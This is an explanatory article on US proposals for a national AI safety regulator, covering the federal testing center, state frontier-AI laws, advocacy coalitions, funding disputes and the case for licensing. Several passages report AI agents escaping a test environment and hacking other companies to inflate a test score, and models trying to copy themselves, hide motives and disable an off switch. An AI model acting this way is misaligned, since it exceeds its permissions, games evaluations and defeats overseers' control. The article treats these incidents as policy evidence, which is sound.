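# Campaigns and proposals for a national AI safety commission or regulator

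## What a national AI safety commission or regulator is, and what exists now

A national AI safety commission or regulator is a public body that oversees, or would oversee, the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Legislators often define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it; California's 2025 law sets the threshold at 10^26 calculations. A legislature might allow the body only to study these systems and give advice, or it might give the body the power to keep one off the market.

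As of December 2026, the United States has no AI regulator. It has a small federal testing center that works with companies by agreement, three state laws that attorneys general enforce, and some voluntary arrangements between the White House and the largest developers. Advocacy groups, AI company employees and members of both parties in Congress want to add a new national body, and their proposals differ mostly in what it could compel a company to do.

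### Three kinds of body

The word "commission" covers bodies with very different powers. A study commission investigates a question, publishes recommendations that nobody has to follow, and then dissolves. The best-known American example is the 9/11 Commission, which Congress set up in 2002. It could summon witnesses, but it could only recommend changes, not enact them itself. In July 2004 it proposed a single head for the US intelligence agencies, and Congress created the post by statute that December.

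A standards body is permanent, but it also cannot compel companies to act. It tests products, develops ways of measuring them and writes guidance that companies may adopt or ignore. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, does this in fields ranging from atomic clocks to encryption. Its guidance becomes binding only when a legislature writes it into law or a large customer writes it into a contract.

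A regulator is a permanent public body with legal power to make and enforce binding rules for an industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a title like the 9/11 Commission's, but it is a regulator. No company may build or run a nuclear power plant in the United States without its license. Comparisons to other regulated technologies are common in the AI debate. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants the government to regulate frontier models the way it regulates nuclear weapons and airplanes, according to Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*.

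### The powers a regulator may hold

Regulators differ a good deal in what they can do. Their usual powers, from weak to strong, are these:

- Gathering information: the regulator can require companies to hand over documents, data and reports of accidents. Companies listed on a stock exchange file such reports on their finances with the Securities and Exchange Commission.
- Testing: the regulator can examine the product itself instead of relying on the company's account of it. The federal highway safety agency buys new cars and crashes them.
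- Making rules: the regulator can write requirements that bind every company in the industry, usually after it has published a draft and taken comments. The Environmental Protection Agency sets limits on car exhaust in this way.
- Fining: the regulator can impose a money penalty on a company that breaks a rule, or ask a court to impose one.
- Ordering corrections: the regulator can issue a corrective order, a binding instruction to a company to fix a stated fault. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does so when it tells airlines to inspect or replace a part by a certain date.
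- Licensing: the law forbids an activity until the regulator permits it, as with nuclear power plants.
- Stopping a product: the regulator can forbid the sale or use of something already on the market. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, and kept it out of service for 20 months.

The ranking is rough, since a very large fine may worry a company more than an order to repair a small fault. Licensing also requires the company to satisfy the regulator before anyone uses the product, whereas a regulator that can only stop products must find the danger and act on it after the company has released the product.

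Companies can also voluntarily give a government information and let it test their models, which requires no regulator. The US federal government now deals with frontier models this way.

### The federal testing center

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its priorities changed at the same time, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows American science and technology policy. The center was to serve as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, help companies develop voluntary standards, and sign voluntary agreements to evaluate models for national security risks, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

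By November 2026 the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Bills and letters from before that autumn call it CAISI, and NIST's website uses both names.

The center's work with companies is voluntary, and a developer can legally decline to sign an agreement with it. In 2026 the center announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) described them as covering tests before a model's release, assessments afterwards and research on AI security. CAISI cannot demand access to a model, and it cannot fine a company or delay a release, whatever its tests find.

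It is also unclear how much the center can do with the powers it has. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, described a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. However, NIST lists a draft guide from the center on measuring the extra ability that people gain from AI, which is open for public comment until February 22, 2027, so either the pause in publishing was short or it did not apply to guidance.

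The White House has meanwhile set up its own testing scheme. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to submit their models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency design the classified tests in consultation with others. The administration finalized a framework for voluntary testing in August but had still not released it when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October the White House and several leading companies added a voluntary joint commitment on frontier AI.

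The government did use compulsion once, but it had to rely on a law meant for other purposes. About two weeks after the June order, the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not selectively block foreign users in real time, so it withdrew both models from the public worldwide. The Commerce Department lifted the last of the controls on June 30. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model," Lau and colleagues report. She wanted Congress to set lasting standards instead.

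### The state laws

Only state laws impose binding safety duties written specifically for frontier developers. California acted first, followed by New York and then Illinois in July 2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) | Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) |
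| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; some duties start in 2028 |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Other agency with a role | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency |
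| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and control the gravest risks of their models, and to report serious incidents to the state. The Illinois legislature modeled its law on California's and, like California, placed greater obligations on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report certain incidents, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

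The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, when its whistleblower protections and requirement to file disclosures with the state begin. Its requirements for safety frameworks and audits begin on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the Emergency Management Agency has a role in oversight, but only the attorney general can enforce the law.

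The laws differ mainly on audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe Illinois as the first state to require developers to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, lists independent audits among the elements on which all three states have aligned. This overstates the agreement, although Lehane later credits Illinois with adding them. The auditor checks whether a company has met its legal obligations, which is different from a government laboratory testing the model.

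Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws substantially harmonized and argues that they already work as a national standard, because developers release the same models in these states as everywhere else. Davis Wright Tremaine's view fits the core duties better, since a developer that prepares for Illinois will have covered most of what the other two states require. However, the laws grant only the weaker powers on the list above. They give officials information and let them seek fines after a violation, but none requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Congress could override all three by federal statute, which lawyers call preemption, but it has not done so.

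### How a bill passes Congress

A president can create an office, rename it and ask companies to cooperate. But a true regulator requires a statute, because only Congress can give an agency new powers to impose rules on private companies and punish those that break them.

The House or Senate sends each new bill to the committee responsible for its subject, which may hold hearings, amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills die at this stage because the committee never takes them up. No single committee handles AI. Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), a sheet for congressional staff from a group that campaigns on AI risk, includes committees as different as Senate Banking and House Energy and Commerce. The House Science Committee also handles AI bills and approved ten in one day in June 2026, including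 one that would have NIST run a voluntary program for reporting flaws in AI systems.

To remedy this scattering in the Senate, Senator Hickenlooper urged the candidates for majority leader, in a letter of November 19, to consider a select committee on AI with the power and resources to help the Senate keep up with the technology (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). The committee would consist of senators and work alongside the existing committees, whereas the members of a study commission usually come from outside Congress. Neither body could issue rules to companies.

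A bill that leaves committee needs a simple majority in the House. Passing the Senate is harder because its rules let senators prolong debate indefinitely, and ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes, so a bill with 55 supporters usually fails. Certain budget bills are exempt, but the Senate confines them to taxes and spending, so they can include few of a regulator's powers.

The Senate also has a faster route, unanimous consent, which it uses for many minor bills. A senator asks that the bill pass, and if nobody objects, it does, often without a recorded vote. If even one senator objects, the bill can still pass, but its sponsors must persuade the majority leader to spend days of scarce floor time on it and must find 60 votes. Finally, both chambers must approve the same text and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

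Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of November 3, 2026, and take control in January 2027 (St. George, *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, 2026). They will have 56 votes in the Senate, counting two independents who sit with them. A bill to create a regulator would need at least four Republican senators even if all 56 backed it, and President Trump, whose term runs to January 2029, could still veto it. Bills from the old Congress lapse when the new one begins, so the sponsors of the 2026 proposals will have to reintroduce them. By November 20, Senate Democrats were already debating how to set limits on AI quickly in the new Congress (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026).

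### The four positions

Those who hope to influence the new Congress hold four main positions. Some want a licensing regulator, whose permission a developer would need before releasing a frontier model, or in some versions before training one. Others would place a safety office or board inside an existing department, where it could build on the government's current staff and expertise. Lehane leans this way, asking for a stronger CAISI at the center of federal testing and legal requirements for audits and incident reports.

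Supporters of a study commission want Congress to appoint people to investigate the problem before it commits to a permanent body. Opponents of a new regulator would rely on existing law and companies' voluntary commitments. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group in Washington, welcomed the October accord as a path toward self-regulation but acknowledged that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

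## Who campaigns for a national body, and how

Four blocs in the United States campaign for federal action on frontier models: AI safety groups, consumer and democracy groups, conservative and family groups, and employees of the AI companies. Their public demands mostly concern what companies should have to do, and often don't specify which body would enforce them. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for National Public Radio, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two opposing sides. The blocs disagree about which dangers matter most, and some of their members want to halt the most advanced AI work.

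### AI safety groups

The safety groups worry most about catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or that escapes its developer's control. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbies in Washington. Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023. Its revenue in 2024 was $5.2 million, according to Lucidodata's data page *AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION LTD*. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* names Coefficient Giving, Omidyar Network and Inclusive Abundance Action among the group's funders, and lists "building regulatory muscle" as one of its ten principles.

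Carson's demands respond to a security incident at OpenAI. On July 21, 2026, the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its own model training as a result. Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI*, drew three demands from the episode:

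- Companies should have to report serious incidents, including those that happen during internal training and testing, and preserve the logs.
- Independent auditors should have guaranteed and continuing access to the companies, in partnership with government examiners.
- Binding standards should cover high-risk evaluations inside the companies, which should also reveal more about how they use AI in their own research.

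OpenAI brought in two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Carson objects that OpenAI decided when they came and what they could look at. His plan would require a federal office that employs examiners, as bank regulators do, but he does not say where in the government it should be.

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, is a co-founder, and Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, is a major donor. In February 2026 the institute launched Protect What's Human, a campaign for AI regulation, and said it could spend up to $8 million on it. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced a first investment of six or seven figures in each of five states: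 Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

Two other groups in this bloc work mainly on legislation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit in San Francisco, and Encode began as a youth organization.

### Consumer and democracy groups

Public Citizen, a consumer group with more than a million members and supporters, has campaigned against corporate power since 1971. Branch (2025) testified for the group before the House Financial Services Committee in December 2025. In the testimony, *From Principles to Policy*, Branch argued that the harms of AI "are no longer speculative" and listed faked election material, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, automated discrimination, surveillance of workers and large-scale fraud. Branch asked Congress for a federal floor, a national minimum standard that states may exceed.

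Consumer Reports, which tests products and publishes the results, and Demand Progress, a progressive group that organizes online petitions, belong to the same bloc. These groups long predate frontier models and lobby on many subjects besides AI. More money for this kind of work is coming. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that a coalition of foundations had committed $500 million to Humanity AI, an effort to curb AI developers' influence. The coalition includes Omidyar Network, so at least one large funder supports both this bloc's causes and a leading safety group.

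### Conservative and family groups

Humans First, a conservative group, organized the most demanding of the 2026 letters. In May more than 60 allies of President Trump, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, urged him to support "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before companies deploy them. Requiring government approval amounts to licensing, although that word does not appear in the passages that news outlets quoted. According to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026), even administration officials who favored testing models had backed away from the idea of government approval.

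The letter compares frontier models to nuclear materials, which the government strictly controls, and to aircraft systems, which must pass certification. According to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026), it also says that the public cannot trust AI companies to police themselves. Gizmodo noted that many of the signers are pastors. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* identified others from the AI safety movement, Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI.

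The Decoder described the letter as a request for an executive order. An order would be quicker than a bill, but it would have to be based on an existing statute, and a later president could revoke it.

A larger conservative coalition, the Alliance for a Better Future, includes the Heritage Foundation, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Institute for Family Studies. It says it campaigns for families and "common-sense" limits on AI development. It planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026 on lobbying and on advertisements featuring parents, creators and workers, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*. That is more than the Future of Life Institute's maximum for Protect What's Human, though neither figure measures actual spending.

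### AI company employees

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). According to the statement, the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress until nobody can understand or control the resulting systems. Governments and companies may then need "the option to buy time" to improve security and oversight, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

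The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The number of signers had risen from 1,171 to 1,324 by August 2, when Willison (2026), a software developer, noted it on his blog. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

The statement asks for tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary," as Nolan (2026) described it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. It does not call for a slowdown now or for a regulator. Signers' personal comments differed widely. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the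 race."

### The letter of September 16, 2026

Three of the blocs made shared demands in a public coalition letter in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, which 20 organizations and five individuals addressed to all senators, including leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer.

The signers included the safety groups ARI, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode; the consumer and democracy groups Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Demand Progress Action; and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. No AI company or employee group signed. Individual signers included Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress.

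The letter makes three demands. First, any federal framework must let the government, "not AI companies," set binding and enforceable safety standards. This goes beyond the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which let each developer write its own safety framework and decide how much risk to accept. Under the letter's proposal, officials would make at least some of those decisions.

The second demand is for mandatory, independent evaluation of advanced models and of how companies develop them. The signers want evaluators to examine a model before a company deploys it, even if only the company's own staff will use it. Their reasons are that models had recently escaped human oversight and that voluntary openness reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow." The proposed evaluation is broader than the yearly compliance audit in Illinois.

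Third, the signers want Congress to set a federal floor, meaning strong national rules that states can go beyond. They don't want it to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Public Citizen had already made this a central demand in 2025.

The letter calls these three demands the minimum that its signers would expect, and mentions protections for whistleblowers and rules on children's chatbots as further measures that deserve attention. But it names no new agency. Congress could meet the first demand by giving CAISI, the federal testing center, the power to make rules, or by creating a separate regulator. The letter also leaves these points open:

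- which developers the standards would cover, since it sets no threshold of computing power or revenue
- who would choose and pay the independent evaluators
- what penalty a company would face for breaking a standard
- whether the government could stop the release of a model that failed its evaluation

The vagueness probably made it easier for so many groups to sign. A consumer group that wants strong state laws and a safety group that wants a federal licensing agency can both accept "binding" standards. They would find it harder to agree on a bill, which has to settle all four points.

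### How the groups campaign

Letters take little time or money, and campaigners often time them to follow an event in the news. In a letter published nine days after OpenAI revealed the July incident, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) called it a "warning shot" and urged the Trump administration to investigate, with the support of independent auditors. The administration could have started an investigation without Congress. The September letter went to the Senate because binding standards need a statute.

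Campaign groups also work, less visibly, with the staff who advise members of Congress and draft their bills. Most of these staff cover several subjects and cannot follow AI closely, so groups offer them briefings and reference material such as the Future of Life Institute's guide for staffers. Groups also write model bills, which legislators can introduce unchanged or adapt. In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which often means the group helped write it. Encode and the Secure AI Project, which both signed the September letter, were among the sponsors of the state's 2025 law.

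Petitions rely on the number or fame of their signers. The Future of Life Institute's statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities, started with hundreds of signers. They included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and five Nobel laureates, according to Hardin. Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, also signed it.

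Advertising reaches people who would never read a policy statement, and it often makes a different argument. The institute's advertisements for Protect What's Human praise "the hands who built this country" and focus on work, family and children. For another audience, the institute, the British nonprofit ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation have worked with online influencers on warnings that superintelligence could threaten humanity's future. TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* summarized a Washington Post investigation of that influencer effort.

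Campaigners also rely on people who speak from experience. Megan Garcia brought the first US lawsuit against an AI chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She testified at a Senate hearing in September 2025 and later spoke for Protect What's Human. Insiders can attract even more attention. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. The warning spread widely, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an "online panic." Days later Amodei called for a slower pace of frontier development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. The coalition letter followed within the week and cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason for the Senate to act.

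### Where the blocs disagree

According to *The AI Factions*, Gage's guide from the Higher Ground Institute, one faction of campaigners uses "safety" to mean extinction risk and another uses it to mean bias and discrimination. The September letter obscures this difference. It warns of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks," but its signers include Public Citizen, which had told Congress about fraud and faked images less than a year earlier.

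Some civil society groups think talk of extinction harms their cause. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that company leaders saw the power of the extinction story and promoted it, and that politicians and journalists probably found it easier to relate to than statistical bias. On this view, warnings about future catastrophe help the companies by drawing attention away from harm their products already do. The September letter is some evidence against a simple trade-off between the two concerns, since the safety groups that signed it asked for binding rules and the protection of state laws, which many in the industry oppose.

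The disagreement affects how a national body should be designed. Someone worried about catastrophe will want a body with expertise in weapons and cybersecurity that examines a few very capable models, preferably before release. Fraud, discrimination and harm to children can come from much weaker models and from thousands of companies that build products on them. A body set up for those problems would need to take complaints and work with existing consumer and civil rights agencies. One regulator could do both jobs, but it would need more staff and a wider legal mandate.

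The blocs also disagree about whether regulation is enough. Carson wants companies to keep building under public supervision, and writes that the OpenAI incident "is not a reason to panic about AI." The Future of Life Institute supports ordinary safety rules but also wants to prohibit superintelligence, which testing and reporting alone would not achieve. A licensing regulator could serve either aim, because it could impose a pause by refusing licenses. This helps explain why opponents of a pause distrust licensing proposals even when the sponsors say they want development to continue.

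### The charge that a few donors fund the movement

Critics say that the safety movement is much narrower than its long lists of signers suggest. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex." He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation or a moratorium. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors: Tallinn, Buterin, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports her conclusion that the movement is "top down," not grassroots.

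These donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. By September 2026 senior Pentagon officials were attacking it by name. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described the attacks as an attempt to discredit worries about AI before they turn into legislation. Journalists also made accusations. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) said that Anthropic's allies back organizations that warn about AI, and *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

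The funders' own records support part of the charge. Open Philanthropy, the Moskovitz-funded organization now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $3 million over two years to ARI. That averages $1.5 million a year, a large amount for a group with revenue of $5.2 million in 2024, but far from all of its income. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy who posts online as lukeprog also invited people to start right-of-center groups working on catastrophic AI risk, with millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions. But the grantmaker added in the same post that years of searching had turned up only a few good opportunities, which suggests that money alone could not easily produce such groups.

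Some of the larger spending figures are misleading. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, reported that a network around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion, but by the same account, candidates, political groups and AI safety organizations together received about $611 million, roughly a tenth of that. Pixel Envy's blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the New York Post's coverage of the report deceptive. As evidence that donations had changed public opinion, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to show what the donations did.

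The groups and their funders reply that accepting a donation does not mean taking orders. ARI says it runs independently of its donors and takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. In the same article, Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, argued that wealthy people's belief in a risk is no argument against it, and that most of the public's fears concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the donors' main concern. The second point became weaker three months later, when the Future of Life Institute began running advertisements about jobs and children.

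Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, concedes that many well-funded groups are spreading warnings about AI, but says that industry insiders are promoting the attacks on those groups. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and their leaders had given more than $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections. Some of that money supports regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which backs candidates who favor safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

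The donor charge is strongest against the specialist safety groups, whose funding is concentrated. It explains much less about Public Citizen, which has a million members and supporters, or about the family groups and pastors who came to the issue through other concerns. The safety groups may also become more dependent on the industry's success. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic listed in November. A group that refuses corporate donations could still get much of its budget from people whose wealth depends on the companies it wants the government to regulate.

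## The case for a regulator that can license or refuse AI models

A licensing regulator could keep a frontier model off the market until its officials judged the model safe enough. Supporters want it to have that power because they think the weaker powers would come into use too late. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some frontier models could cause harm that nobody can reverse.
2. Fines and lawsuits follow the harm, and no payment could make up for a catastrophe.
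3. Companies in a race will not hold back alone, even when their leaders see the danger.
4. A company should therefore need the government's permission before it releases such a model, and perhaps before it trains one.

### The argument and the objections to it

The usual objection to talk of irreversible harm is that no model has yet caused a catastrophe. President Trump wrote in September 2026 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX," according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Supporters of licensing point to what models have already done. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July to get the answers to a test, and Semafor noted that researchers have caught models trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch. These cases show that models can get around controls, but they are weaker evidence of permanent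 harm, since a break-in at a software company is far less serious than a catastrophe.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run, is a better example of an irreversible step. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall the copies or repair their safeguards. If the model could help someone make a dangerous virus, an order to withdraw it would achieve very little. This is much less of a problem when the company runs the model only on its own computers. Anthropic, for example, was able to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in June.

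Critics of licensing also say that the prospect of paying damages in a lawsuit gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that lawsuits work better than safety rules when the company knows more about the risk than officials do. Rules work better when the harm could exceed what the company can pay, or when victims would struggle to trace it to the company.

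Developers of frontier models understand them better than any official does, which favors lawsuits over licensing. But no AI company could pay the damages if its model helped to start a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19, which the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. A company that would go bankrupt long before paying in full has no financial reason to guard against the rest of the loss. The case for licensing is therefore strongest for the largest harms, and lawsuits could still deal with smaller ones.

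More than 1,100 industry employees supported the claim about racing in July, when they said that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. But companies do sometimes hold back. OpenAI paused its training after the July incident, and the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a slower pace in September. Supporters of licensing reply that a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said that voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry," according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

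Foreign competition is a harder problem for them. Roll Call reports that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement, and that Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." A license could cover foreign models that Americans use, but it could not stop a foreign developer from training a dangerous model and releasing it elsewhere. The harm from a delay depends on the size of the American lead. A 90-day review matters much more if foreign companies are a month behind than if they are a year behind.

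One objection is that officials may be unable to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has warned that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough," according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Ho wants companies to report harmful events as well, so that the government can learn about the technology as it develops. Supporters can reply that the regulator could attach conditions to a license, monitor how people use the model and withdraw permission later. Licensing also requires the company to show that its model is safe, so a model is not released while the evidence is unclear. This protects the public from dangerous models but also withholds useful ones, and the records of nuclear, drug and aviation regulators show both effects.

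A license required only at release would not have prevented the July incident, because OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing. Anyone who sees that incident as the main reason for licensing should want it required before training or internal use. Officials would then supervise research as well as products, which is much more intrusive.

### Where the idea came from

Lawyers proposed versions of AI licensing years before ChatGPT. Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) called for an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could sell uncertified systems but would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Certification would limit a company's liability. The agency could not forbid anything and would rely on the fear of lawsuits to make companies seek its approval. Congress never created it, but later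 proposals for government-licensed private assessors offer companies a similar bargain.

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) went further, proposing a new agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. The agency would sort algorithms by risk and require companies to disclose information about some of them. It would keep the most dangerous off the market until trials had shown they were safe and effective. Congress did not create this agency either.

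The idea reached a much larger audience on May 16, 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. Altman said the government might consider "licensing and testing requirements for development and release" of models above a capability threshold (The Washington Times, 2023). A new American or global agency would issue the licenses (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). Gary Marcus of New York University and Christina Montgomery of IBM also testified (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Marcus wanted a safety review like the FDA's before companies deployed a system widely. Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI over rules for the technology itself.

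Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led that subcommittee. In September 2023 they published a short framework for a law. Under it, an independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, and could audit them. The framework remained an outline, and the frontier-model bill they introduced two years later did not include a licensing requirement.

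Altman also moved away from the proposal. Fortune (2025) described his next major Senate testimony, in May 2025, as "worlds away" from the first. He said that the country needed to keep doing what had worked for so long. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that by September 2026 he was again among the industry leaders calling for more government oversight, but oversight can be much weaker than licensing.

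### Three bills

Members of Congress have introduced three bills that would put a government check before the release of a frontier model. Five senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026.

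| | Safety Review Office bill (S. 5616) | Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations in training, available to US users, and either general-purpose or designed for biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber work | Over 10^26 operations in training | 10^25 or more operations in training |
| What the developer submits | Results of an evaluation that the government designs and the developer runs | Code, training data, weights and design details, on request | Plans before development, and access to its computer systems and buildings |
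| Who decides on release | An Under Secretary of Commerce, with appeal to the Secretary | The developer, once it takes part in Energy Department testing | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Penalty | Up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model; fines of up to $1 million a day | Fines of at least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison in some cases; 10-year bans from the industry |

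#### The AI Safety Review Office
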